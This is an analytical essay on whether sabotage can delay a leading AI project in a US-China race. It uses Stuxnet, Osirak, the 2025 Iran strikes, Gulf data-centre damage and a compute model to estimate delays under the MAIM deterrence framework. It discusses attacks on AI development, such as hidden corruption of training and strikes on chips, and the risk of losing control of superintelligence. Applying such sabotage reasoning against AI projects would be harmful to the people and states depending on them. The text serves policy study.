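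The companies' behaviour in 2026 also suggests that 10 to 12 days could be too low. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, though it probably delayed research by less than that. If the leader discovered a foreign intruder two or three times in a year and paused like that each time, it could easily lose more time than Dean expects it to lose to Chinese sabotage in all of 2027.

The follower has only one good attack, so its timing matters. An outage sets the leader back more once AI does most of the leader's research, which is a reason for the follower to wait. But waiting also gives the leader's AI defenders more time to find the flaw, and in Dean's forecast they improve fastest during those months.

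## How long did sabotage delay weapons programmes in the past?

Forecasts of AI sabotage rest mostly on judgment, but states have attacked each other's nuclear programmes. Analysts have spent years estimating the resulting delays and still disagree. Estimates for Stuxnet, a computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment that came to light in 2010, range from no delay to five years or more. Public data on Iran's output support a delay of a few months at most.

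### The damage at Natanz

A centrifuge enriches uranium gas by spinning it, which raises the share of the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need about 3.5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, engineers linked centrifuges in groups of 164 called cascades. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported every few months on how many centrifuges were running and how much uranium they had enriched. The main independent estimates of Stuxnet's effect start from those reports.

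Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from the reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, between 11% and 12% of the 8,692 it had installed. But officials close to the IAEA thought that as many as 10% might fail in a normal year without sabotage. At that rate, Iran lost as many centrifuges as it would normally lose in about 14 months, but in a much shorter time.

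Albright and his co-authors considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the broken centrifuges, though they couldn't rule out poor manufacturing. They didn't estimate how long the breakages delayed Iran's programme. They thought the attack had failed if it was meant to destroy the whole plant, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to cause limited damage and stay hidden. In a February 2011 update, reported by Dawn, they called the effect significant even though Iran had kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium.

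### Counting machines, uranium or time to a bomb

The best-known official estimate is much longer than a few months. In 2012 David Sanger reported, in an article published in The Irish Times as *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, that the Obama administration's internal estimates were that the cyberattacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. His sources were anonymous because the operation was still secret, and some experts inside and outside the government doubted the figure. No published calculation supports it, and a government has an interest in believing that its own operation worked.

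In 2010, American officials claimed that technical problems at Natanz had left Iran three to five years away from being able to build a bomb. Earlier estimates had been a year or less. Some journalists later combined this claim with the news about Stuxnet and concluded that a cyber attack had delayed Iran's programme by years.

Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, checked whether the inspectors' numbers could support such a long delay. Iran had 30 cascades running in May 2009 and 24 in November, and it stayed at 23 or 24 for most of 2010. That is a drop of 20% to 23%, which lasted about 18 months. The formula for a slowdown, D = s × T, then gives

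D = 20% to 23% × 18 months = about 4 months.

A loss of this size can't turn one year into three. With 23% fewer machines, a year's work takes less than 16 months.

Jones didn't think Iran had lost even the four months, because its output went up while the machines were missing.

| Period | Cascades running | Enriched uranium per month |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2009 | About 30 | 57 kg |
| August to October 2009 | Falling to 24 | 57 kg |
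| November 2009 to January 2010 | 23 or 24 | 78 kg |
| May to early August 2010 | 23 or 24 | 80 kg |
| August to October 2010 | Rising to 29 | 91 kg |

Jones calculated that Iran was getting about 75% more out of each centrifuge than in 2009. Barzashka also used IAEA data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) and judged that Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she accepted that output might have grown faster without the attack, but she saw no setback.

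Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studied the case in 2013, credited Stuxnet with slightly more effect. He concluded that it produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" at best, as quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. Rebecca Slayton put the delay at less than three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*.

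| Who made the estimate | Basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab, a security company | Progress towards a bomb | Perhaps 5 years or more |
| Obama administration | Progress towards a bomb | 18 months to 2 years |
| Jones | Cascades running | About 4 months |
| Slayton | Nuclear programme as a whole | Less than 3 months |
| Jones | Uranium enriched | None |
| Barzashka | Uranium enriched | No visible setback |

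Output is a better measure than the number of centrifuges, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. But output alone doesn't show how much raw material was used. Albright and his co-authors noticed that from February to August 2010, Iran fed more uranium gas into its cascades for each kilogram of enriched uranium it got out. Feeding more gas through a centrifuge can raise its output while wasting more of the uranium. Iran may therefore have made up for some of the missing centrifuges by using up raw material faster.

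Governments care about the time to a bomb, which is also the hardest measure to estimate. In early 2011 Jones thought Iran could turn its stock into enough uranium for one bomb in two and a half months. PBS (2011) reported the American estimate as about a year and the estimate from Albright's institute as six months with preparation. These figures cover only the uranium, and a working weapon also needs a design, mechanical parts and a way to deliver it. Because analysts disagreed this much about the time remaining, they were bound to disagree about how much Stuxnet had added to it.

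### What would Iran have done without the attack?

Every estimate of a past delay depends on a guess about what would have happened without the sabotage. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built far better centrifuges if its engineers hadn't been trying to explain why their existing ones kept breaking. Iran fired people and took working machines offline while it looked for the cause.

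Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Iran had enriched about 1,200 kg of uranium to 3.5% by late November 2009. In August 2010 it reached 1,900 kg, which he considers enough for one bomb after further enrichment. How much sooner Iran would have reached that amount without sabotage depends on assumptions about the missing machines.

| Assumption about Iran without Stuxnet | Output per month | Delay in reaching 1,900 kg |
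|---|---|---|
| Output stays at the 2009 level | 57 kg | None; Iran arrives earlier than expected |
| 30 cascades run at the 2010 output per machine | About 100 kg | Just under 2 months |
| Every installed centrifuge runs at the 2010 output per machine | About 180 kg | Just under 5 months |

The last assumption overstates the delay, because fewer than half of the installed centrifuges were enriching uranium in November 2009 and Iran could hardly have started all the others at once. Even with that assumption, the delay comes to less than five months. A delay of 18 months or more requires assuming that Stuxnet also held back later improvements, such as the better centrifuges Sanger mentioned. That could be true, but the inspectors' reports can't confirm it.

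Even if Stuxnet slowed Iran's enrichment, it may not have delayed a bomb. PBS described a wide consensus that Iran was unlikely to rush for a bomb in 2011 or 2012, because inspectors would probably notice within two months if it diverted its uranium.

### The strikes of June 2025

Estimates of the delay also differed after a much more violent attack. In June 2025, after nine days of Israeli strikes, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site near Isfahan. A preliminary assessment by the American Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. On July 2 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the strikes had set Iran back one to two years, probably closer to two.

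Both figures came from the same department within two weeks of each other. The first was made before analysts could know much about the damage underground, and the second came from an administration whose president had already declared the sites obliterated. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in late June that Iran could have some cascades enriching uranium again within months. That is compatible with Parnell's estimate, because restarting a few cascades takes far less time than rebuilding a whole programme.

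Neither measure shows how far Iran was from a bomb. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. Afterwards, inspectors could not check where this stock was. If it survived, Iran would need only a small number of working centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade; otherwise, Iran would have to repeat years of enrichment.

An AI project's saved model weights are comparable to this stock because they preserve most of what its past research produced. Counting only destroyed chips would therefore overstate the delay.

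### Did the attack on Osirak speed Iraq up?

An attack can also make its target try harder. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The Carnegie Endowment describes this as a clear setback for Saddam Hussein's plans, though not the end of his ambitions. Iraq rebuilt its programme in secret, but progress was slow, and in 1991 he had no nuclear weapon to deter the coalition that drove his army out of Kuwait.

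The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no real weapons programme before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and that the raid caused Saddam to start one. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later, despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

The two accounts agree that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 and that it lost time when it lost the reactor. They differ over what Iraq intended in 1981. If Saddam was already set on a bomb, the raid delayed it, possibly by many years. If he was undecided, the raid may have brought the bomb closer. In that case, his own decision to invade Kuwait stopped him by leading to a war and then to inspections, neither of which Israel could have counted on.

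Barzashka makes a similar argument about Stuxnet. She thinks that if Iran wanted a bomb, Stuxnet helped it on balance, because it made the Iranians protect their plants better and convinced the rest of the world that Iran had suffered a major setback, which let Iran make progress quietly.

An attack on a leading AI project could backfire in the same way and much faster. Iraq had to train people and build plants, but a government could give an AI project chips that already exist, as the American government does in *AI 2027*. Suppose an attack delays the leader by three weeks at the start of a nine-month race, and the government responds by providing enough computing power to speed up the project's research by 10%. The speedup saves about three and a half weeks, so the leader finishes slightly earlier than it would have without the attack. An attack might also convince an undecided government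 that superintelligence is worth racing for.

### From centrifuges to chips

Iran began to produce enriched uranium in 2007 and still had no bomb in June 2025. A four-month delay is less than 2% of that time. In an AI race with a six-month lead, the same delay would use up two thirds of the lead, and a leader that could lose only three months and still gain a decisive advantage would lose its chance of one. Even the three-month upper limit from Slayton, who argued that Stuxnet achieved little, would be half the lead.

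But an AI project would probably recover faster than Iran, which took a year to get from 24 working cascades back to 29. AI companies, as described earlier, restart training within minutes of most hardware failures, and they can often move work to other chips. If an attack held a project's research 20% to 23% below its normal speed throughout a race that would otherwise last nine months, the delay would be 2.3 to 2.7 months. To do that, the attacker would have to keep causing new damage for nearly a year while the defender looked for it.

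On the other hand, an AI project has less slack. Iran could lose 1,000 centrifuges without losing output partly because so many of its machines weren't enriching uranium. A frontier project that is short of computing power has few idle chips, so losing any would slow it immediately. It would also be trying to finish as soon as possible, which Iran apparently was not, so most of the time it lost would delay completion.

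Attackers of an AI project might also be less restrained than Stuxnet's planners. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay argues that the need for secrecy limited what Stuxnet could do. Its planners made enrichment less efficient rather than causing a sudden breakdown, apparently because they feared discovery. That made sense for an operation they hoped to continue for years. A follower whose rival is two months from superintelligence has little reason to save its best attack for later, so it might accept discovery in return for more damage.

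Slayton's explanation for Stuxnet's poor results applies only partly to AI projects. She argues that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, mainly because they needed detailed knowledge of how the plant worked. Engineers often don't write such knowledge down, so the attackers needed spies as well as hackers. Attackers would face the same problem with a data centre's machinery. But much of an AI project consists of code and data, which an attacker could damage without knowing how to break a machine. Slayton considers breaking into information systems much cheaper than causing precise physical damage.

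An attacker would also have more trouble measuring its success against an AI project. Inspectors regularly counted Iran's centrifuges and published the results, yet experts still disagree about how long sabotage delayed the programme. Nobody publishes a count of an AI project's working chips or failed experiments, and its best models may stay secret for months. A follower that believed it had gained three months might have gained only two weeks, and might learn this too late to attack again.

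### How well does the comparison with Iran hold up?

Hendrycks and Khoja describe mutual assured AI malfunction as "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They hope it can delay a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states agree on a more stable arrangement.

The Iranian case supports part of this. The United States attacked more than once before Iran had the weapon, and didn't need an Iranian attack as a reason. Iran still had no bomb 15 years after Stuxnet, but sanctions, inspections, negotiations and Iran's own choices all contributed to the delay, and nobody can say how much of it came from sabotage.

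However, the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and was in no danger of losing a race to Iran. If an attack delayed Iran by only three months, the United States could try something else. A follower in an AI race would be attacking a project that is ahead of it and probably has better AI for defence, and the follower might not get a second chance. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber attacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. If he is right, the Iranian case is better evidence for what a leader could do to a follower than for the reverse.

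At three months each, it would also take eight successful attacks of Stuxnet's size to delay a programme by two years, and Barzashka expects each attack to make the target more alert. If each attack caused two thirds as much delay as the one before, the total could never exceed nine months. That is longer than most estimates of the lead, so such a campaign could still let a follower overtake, but it would fall well short of the years that Hendrycks and Khoja want.

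They also expect this kind of pressure to push rivals towards agreements. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. In November 2013, Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme while talks continued. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but Barzashka thinks Stuxnet made a diplomatic solution harder. The agreement came roughly four years after the centrifuges broke, and an AI race with a lead of a few months may not leave that much time for talks.

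## How much longer would physical attacks delay a project?

Physical attacks on chips and chip factories could delay a project by roughly one to five years, according to a quantitative model from 2026. That is longer than a lead of three to nine months, and far longer than the delays Dean expects from cyber attacks. But to cause the long delays, an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, many of them in a country with nuclear weapons. Destroying data centres alone delays a project much less, because new chips soon replace the lost ones.

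### How the model works

The model compares the same project with and without an attack, and the delay is the difference between the two arrival dates. The model counts only lost computing power, not harm to staff, model weights or secrets.

The analysis first sets targets for a superhuman AI researcher and for superintelligence. The targets are measured in effective compute, which is the amount of computation a project can do, adjusted for how efficient its algorithms are. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computation, each chip counts as two.

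The author then forecasts how many chips each country will have, taking the growth of the world's supply from Dean and each country's share from other data. The author estimates that China has about 14% of the world's AI computing power, and expects this share to fall to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

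In the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, a project that loses chips to an attack has less computation for training and also improves its algorithms more slowly. Removing those chips from the forecast and recalculating when the project reaches the target gives an estimate of the delay.

The chip and software forecasts both come from people behind *AI 2027*, so the model isn't independent evidence about how fast AI will advance. If AI speeds up research less than they expect, an attack would cause a longer delay than the model predicts.

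### Delays from each kind of attack

| What the attacker destroys | Delay in the model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of installed chips, once | Very short |
| Chip factories | Nearly ten times as long at its peak, but short once the project has most of the chips it needs |
| Installed chips and chip factories | Not much longer at its peak, but still long late in the race |
| Both, followed by 90% of new chips every month | Much longer than from a single attack |

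In these cases, no attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. The author's range of one to five years covers physical attacks in general, including earlier ones.

Destroying data centres alone may delay a project by no more than the leader's head start. If the peak delay from attacks on chip factories is five years, the peak for data centres is a little over a tenth of that, or six to seven months. That is about the central estimate of the lead, even though the attacker may have destroyed 90% of the country's AI chips.

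### Why a project recovers so quickly

A simplified calculation shows why such a large loss costs so little time. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, which is roughly what Kokotajlo and his colleagues assumed for China in mid-2026. An attack destroys a share x of the chips, but new ones keep arriving on schedule. If superintelligence needs K times as many chips as the country had just before the attack, the delay in years is

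D = log₂(1 + x/K).

If a country needs K chips and an attack destroys x, it has to wait until its stock would have reached K + x without the attack, instead of K. The larger K is, the shorter the delay. If the country already has all the chips it needs, losing 90% of them delays it by 11 months. If it needs four times as many as it has, it will build most of them after the attack anyway, and the same loss delays it by three and a half months.

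Attacks on chip factories follow the opposite pattern. The table compares the delays when an attack also cuts the supply of new chips by 90% and the factories stay closed.

| Chips needed, compared with the stock before the attack | 90% of installed chips destroyed | Supply of new chips cut by 90% | Both | Both, and 90% of later arrivals destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11 months | None | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
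| Twice as many | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Four times as many | 3.5 months | 3 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

These numbers follow the same pattern as the 2026 model's results, though they do not come from that model. Cutting the supply does not delay a project that already has enough chips. Combining the two attacks adds little to the longest delay, but the delay no longer depends on when the attack happens. The numbers in the last column are so much higher because the closed factories remove 90% of new chips and the continuing attacks remove 90% of the rest, leaving one in a hundred.

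The simplified calculation leaves out better algorithms, which shorten all of these delays. Suppose that each year they halve the number of chips needed. For a project that already had enough chips, the delay from losing 90% of them falls from 11 months to 7.5 months. The delay from both attacks falls from 3.3 years to 1.7, and the delay from continuing destruction falls from 6.5 years to 2.7. In reality, algorithms would improve more slowly after an attack, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But an attack on computing power can't undo discoveries the project has already made, and research continues on the surviving chips.

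The delay also depends on how fast the country was building before the attack. If its stock of chips doubled every two years instead of every year, every delay in the table would be twice as long. Shortages of electricity or factory capacity could slow growth that much.

### The best time to attack is the hardest to justify

Attacking chip factories delays a project most early on, when the project still needs many more chips than it has. An early attacker also has fewer sites to destroy, because its rival has built fewer data centres. But the earlier a government attacks, the less evidence it has that its rival is close to superintelligence, or that superintelligence would be as dangerous as the government fears.

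In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a government that wanted to attack a year before superintelligence would have to do so in December 2026, three months before the superhuman coder exists, with only a forecast to rely on. By the autumn of 2027, the evidence is much stronger, but OpenBrain has probably installed most of the chips it needs. Closing chip factories would no longer delay the project much, so the attacker would have to destroy data centres as well.

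A government could try to attack as soon as AI reaches a clear milestone, such as the superhuman coder. That would leave nine months in the scenario and about a year in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast. If the leader's chips double in a year, its stock at the milestone is half of what it will need. According to the simplified calculation, cutting the supply by 90% at that point would still delay the project by two and a half years if algorithms didn't improve, but by less if AI was already improving them quickly.

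### Handing the surviving chips to one company

A government can make up much of the loss by giving one project the chips that other companies were using. In the 2026 model's version of this, the leading company receives 90% of the country's surviving computing power and of any built later. It then stops serving customers and uses all its computing power for research. When the government does this in the same month as an attack on both data centres and chip factories, the delay nearly disappears.

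*AI 2027* illustrates how this could happen. In its scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power in August 2027, and all American companies together have 70%.

| Share of American chips destroyed | OpenBrain's share of the original world total, without pooling | With 90% of American chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 31.5% |
| 68% | 6.4% | About 20% |
| 90% | 2% | 6.3% |

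The table assumes that every company loses the same proportion of its chips. If the government then gave OpenBrain the other companies' surviving chips, an attack that destroyed half of all the chips would leave OpenBrain with more computing power than before. The attacker would have to destroy about 68% just to keep OpenBrain from gaining any.

An attack on chip factories alone could backfire even more easily, because it leaves installed chips intact. The model's author considers a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan to cut off American chips, but this scares the American government into pooling the chips it already has. The leading project could then end up with more computing power than if China had done nothing.

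But the government could have pooled its chips without an attack, as it does in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* to help win the race. In that case, an attack that destroys half the leader's own chips still leaves it much worse off, because it would have received the pooled chips anyway. Pooling therefore offsets the damage only if it wouldn't have happened without the attack.

This defence also helps the United States more than China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American foreign-policy think tank CSIS, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its labs can nearly match American ones. China would then have few chips elsewhere to replace those lost in an attack.

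The transfer would also take longer than it does in the model. Companies use different chips and software, and many of the chips would be in data centres that were not built to work together. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent needs about a month to run a stolen model efficiently on its own hardware, and a project taking over several companies' damaged data centres might well need longer.

### What happened to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

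*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that American AI research was vulnerable to sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 provided some evidence of how long a damaged data centre takes to recover.

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported structural damage and disrupted power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). In early March, the company warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

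Two months later, AWS still couldn't run customers' applications normally in either country. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported on May 5 that full recovery could take nearly half a year. The outage would last about six months if that period began with the first strikes, or about eight if it began with AWS's April 30 update.

These were cloud data centres rather than AI training sites, so they are only a rough guide to how long a frontier project would need to recover. Iran hit Amazon's sites several times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, and a renewed war was still possible while the company planned its repairs. A site outside a war zone might recover faster, but a frontier data centre full of scarce chips could take longer to replace than an ordinary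 one.

A six-month outage at one site isn't a six-month delay for a project with several. If the site held 30% of the project's chips, and research slowed by the same 30%, the delay would be

D = 30% × 6 months = 1.8 months.

An eight-month outage would delay the project by 2.4 months. Either delay would use up less than half of a six-month lead, and the project could shorten it by renting chips elsewhere. A project with all its chips in one place could lose the full six to eight months, so the number of sites matters as much as the repair time.

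Having several sites doesn't help if an attacker damages them at the same time. Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping spare capacity in nearby buildings. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed in the Gulf because several sites were damaged at once. A training project would have a similar problem if its backup site were close to its main one or already in use for other work.

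### Would the attacked country keep building?

The 2026 model assumes that a country continues to build data centres as planned, whatever the cost. This may be its most important assumption, because most of a country's recovery comes from chips it hasn't yet installed. If an attack destroys 90% of the installed chips and the project needs twice as many as it had before, the delay in the simplified calculation is six months. If investors then lost confidence and construction fell to half the planned rate, the delay would be 15 months.

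The model's author expects that after an attack, private investors and insurers would not want to pay for buildings that an enemy might destroy. A government could pay instead, and might consider its AI industry important enough to do so after a rival had attacked it. But the government would also have to protect the new sites, which would take money and time.

Evidence from the Gulf suggests that a regional war wouldn't stop construction elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), the attacks might lead companies to cancel projects in the Gulf, mostly because the region now looked risky. Iran had also threatened Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI then under construction. But the Gulf was unlikely ever to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, and some projects that companies moved out of the region could eventually go to the United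 States.

The supply of chips also looked fairly safe. The Gulf produces about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, but Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, spends less than 3% of its revenue on electricity, so it could afford to pay much more. The analysis was tentative and assumed that the war would not expand dramatically.

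An attack on the United States or Taiwan would be that kind of expansion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that a war could delay advanced AI by many years. The war could destroy chip factories and the specialised plants that equip them, reduce investment, and divert chips to the war effort. The paper quotes Mark Liu, then the chair of TSMC, who said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that its factories would stop working if China invaded.

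That forecast is from 2023, when AI was far less useful to an army. A government at war might now give AI research more chips rather than fewer. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that as armed forces come to depend on AI agents, the data centres that train and run them will become plausible military targets. A country that saw its data centres as militarily important would have a strong reason to rebuild them. But it might use many of the new chips to run military AI, leaving fewer for developing the next model.

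The delay could be much longer than five years if a war wrecked the chip industry and governments had other priorities. But such a war would also delay the attacker, so it would stop the race rather than help the attacker win it.

### Years of delay against months of lead

If an attack delayed only the leader, even the low end of the model's range would let the follower overtake. A leader nine months ahead that lost a year would finish three months behind.

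Attacks on this scale would rarely delay only one side, however. Closing factories in Taiwan would reduce China's supply of imported and smuggled chips as well as America's own supply. The United States would probably also retaliate. What matters for the race is the difference between the two delays:

new lead = old lead − leader's delay + follower's delay.

If China delayed an American leader by 24 months and American retaliation delayed China's project by 20 months, a six-month American lead would shrink to two months. If the retaliation delayed China's project by 30 months instead, the lead would grow to a year.

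The second result may be more likely. The model's author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States and is less able to strike far from home. China also depends so much on Nvidia's chips that attacking the American supply would damage its own project. The American project starts with a large advantage in computing power, and the US government has more chips left to pool.

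An American attack on a trailing Chinese project would be easier, though still very difficult. If it delayed that project by a year, a six-month lead would grow to at least 18 months. That could give the leader enough time to turn superintelligence into power, even if doing so took more than a year. But the United States would be attacking a nuclear-armed country to win a race in which it was already ahead.

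A government might prefer a smaller attack that is less likely to start a war. Against a leader with three months to spare, a delay of slightly more than three months would be enough. By the simplified calculation, a leader that already had enough chips would have to lose about 19% of them, or 35% if better algorithms halved the number needed each year. But smaller losses are also easier to replace. On the figures from *AI 2027*, the American government could more than make up for either loss by giving OpenBrain other companies' chips.

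Time gained through a physical attack may also be less useful for safety. The model's author expects the attacked state to move its AI projects into fortified sites under military or intelligence control and to focus on capabilities that would defeat the new threat. A project delayed two years this way might spend less of its remaining lead on safety than it had planned.

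## Can the threat of a delay deter a project that is ahead?

The threat of a few weeks' delay probably can't deter a leader that is six months ahead, because the leader could lose that time and still win. Physical attacks could delay it much longer, but the follower might not dare to launch them. The better argument for MAIM is that a threat can push the leader towards slower and safer methods even if it doesn't stop the project.

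### The argument for MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals will disable a state's superintelligence project because its success would threaten their survival. The state could lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals are at risk in both cases, so they won't wait to find out which happens. The racing state can foresee this, so it has little to gain from racing.

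Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the measures as a ladder, in which the rivals would begin with mild ones and escalate if these failed. The delays in the table come from the estimates and worked examples given earlier.

| Step on the ladder | Delay to an American leader |
|---|---|
| Espionage | None |
| Covert sabotage | 10 to 12 days over all of 2027 in Dean's forecast, or nine weeks if corruption stays hidden for six |
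| Open cyber attacks | About 16 days for one visible outage |
| Strikes on data centres or their power plants | Almost two months if a site with 30% of the chips is out for six months |
| Wider hostilities | Several months to several years, if the attacker destroys most data centres or closes chip factories |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They write that a state seeking a monopoly must assume that its rivals will disable its project "before it nears completion". Their argument depends on this assumption, and an attack that delays the project by three weeks doesn't justify it. To justify it, the rivals would have to stop the project for good or delay it again every time it recovered.

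Suppose the follower can carry out one successful attack every 13 weeks, and each attack delays the leader by three weeks. The leader still gets ten weeks of research done in every 13, so nine months of research takes just under 12 months. To stop the leader's progress entirely, each attack would have to delay it by the full 13 weeks.

The leader could try to protect its data centres from strikes by burying them. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, or several extra years, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. A leader that is six months ahead can't wait that long. This supports their claim that frontier projects are vulnerable, though sabotage may not stop such a project from finishing.

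Even the delay of some years that MAIM's defenders hope for might be hard to achieve with attacks on computing power alone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If sabotage held a project to a tenth of the computing power it needed for superintelligence, better algorithms would close that gap in about two years at the slow rate and in less than seven months at the fast one. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research too.

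### When would a delay be enough to deter?

David Abecassis of MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will be worse off even if the plan succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Strategists often consider denial less likely to lead to escalation than punishment, but it may not deter a determined state unless failure is almost certain. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project.

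His evidence includes tabletop exercises, including the one behind *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. He had not seen an exercise in which espionage, cyber attacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is limited. Someone has to decide during the exercise how well each attack works, so the results are closer to expert opinion than to a test.

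RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it successfully attacked, so it may as well race and hope that the attack fails.

This can be written as a bet. Let V be what the leader gains by winning the race instead of stopping, p the chance that an attack prevents it from winning, and C whatever a successful attack costs the leader beyond what it would have lost by stopping. Racing is then worth (1 − p)V − pC, and stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters only if

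p > V / (V + C).

If C is zero, as the RAND analysts suggest, stopping isn't the better choice even when an attack has a 99% chance of success. If C equals V, stopping is better when that chance is above 50%. If C is three times V, stopping is better when the chance is above 25%.

Short delays fail this test because they leave p close to zero. A leader with a six-month lead and a three-month conversion time can spare three months, which is longer than either Dean's 10 to 12 days or the nine weeks from hidden corruption. Physical attacks raise p, and they also raise C because they could start a war. The threat then works partly as punishment, which Abecassis considers much more dangerous than denial.

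The calculation assumes that stopping is safe. If the leader suspects that the follower would carry on in secret, stopping could mean losing the race, so V is larger and the threat is weaker. But a cautious government might stop at a lower p than the formula requires because it fears losing a huge investment or starting a war. Abecassis thinks this kind of caution is MAIM's best hope, but he adds that fear of a rival could just as easily make leaders reckless. Hendrycks and his co-authors share this worry, warning that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of their own AI if the alternative were falling behind. A government that would accept that risk is unlikely to stop because of a threatened delay of a few weeks.

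### A threat can change how the leader races

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful without stopping a project. If the follower threatens to attack only over the most dangerous methods, especially fully automated AI research, the leader can continue without those methods instead of having to stop or risk an attack.

Suppose the leader would reach superintelligence in nine months with full automation, or in 12 months if people stayed in charge of the research. If the follower threatens to attack the project only if it is fully automated, the slower method gets the leader there sooner on average whenever the expected delay from an attack is more than three months. A 30% chance of losing a year, which is an expected delay of 3.6 months, would be enough to make the leader switch, but a certain loss of 12 days would not.

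This is a good answer to the RAND objection, because going slowly hurts the leader much less than losing its project. But it still requires the follower to threaten a long delay. The slower method would also use up half of a six-month lead unless the follower slowed down too, so the leader would want proof that the follower had slowed down.

The time a leader could lose to security measures is a stronger reason to take short delays seriously. A leader has to prepare for the worst attack it can imagine rather than the average one, so a follower that could cause only 12 days of delay might provoke security measures that slow the leader by much more. But the leader would want many of these measures anyway, to prevent theft.

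Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival reveals its intent to dominate if it protects its project heavily and refuses inspections and talks, and that other states could then justify stronger measures. But a state that was ahead and only wanted to prevent theft would look much the same from outside.

Wildeford and Delaney object that a project could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's projects are easy to attack, because most AI companies have weak security and powerful states could block the supply of advanced AI hardware for months or years. A blockade that long would outlast almost any estimated lead, but it would have to begin early in the race, as would an attack on chip factories.

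In his review of the debate for IAPS, Oscar Delaney suggests a threat that might require very little of the follower. China could claim to have tampered with American AI models, whether or not it had done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use them for military purposes. This would lengthen the conversion time W rather than delay superintelligence. A leader with a six-month lead and a three-month conversion time would lose its decisive advantage if it had to spend more than three extra months checking its models.

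### Is there time to climb the ladder?

A deterrent threat usually needs a red line, an act that triggers the response. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the clearest one is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. Abecassis objects that this is almost the last possible moment to react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a leader could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

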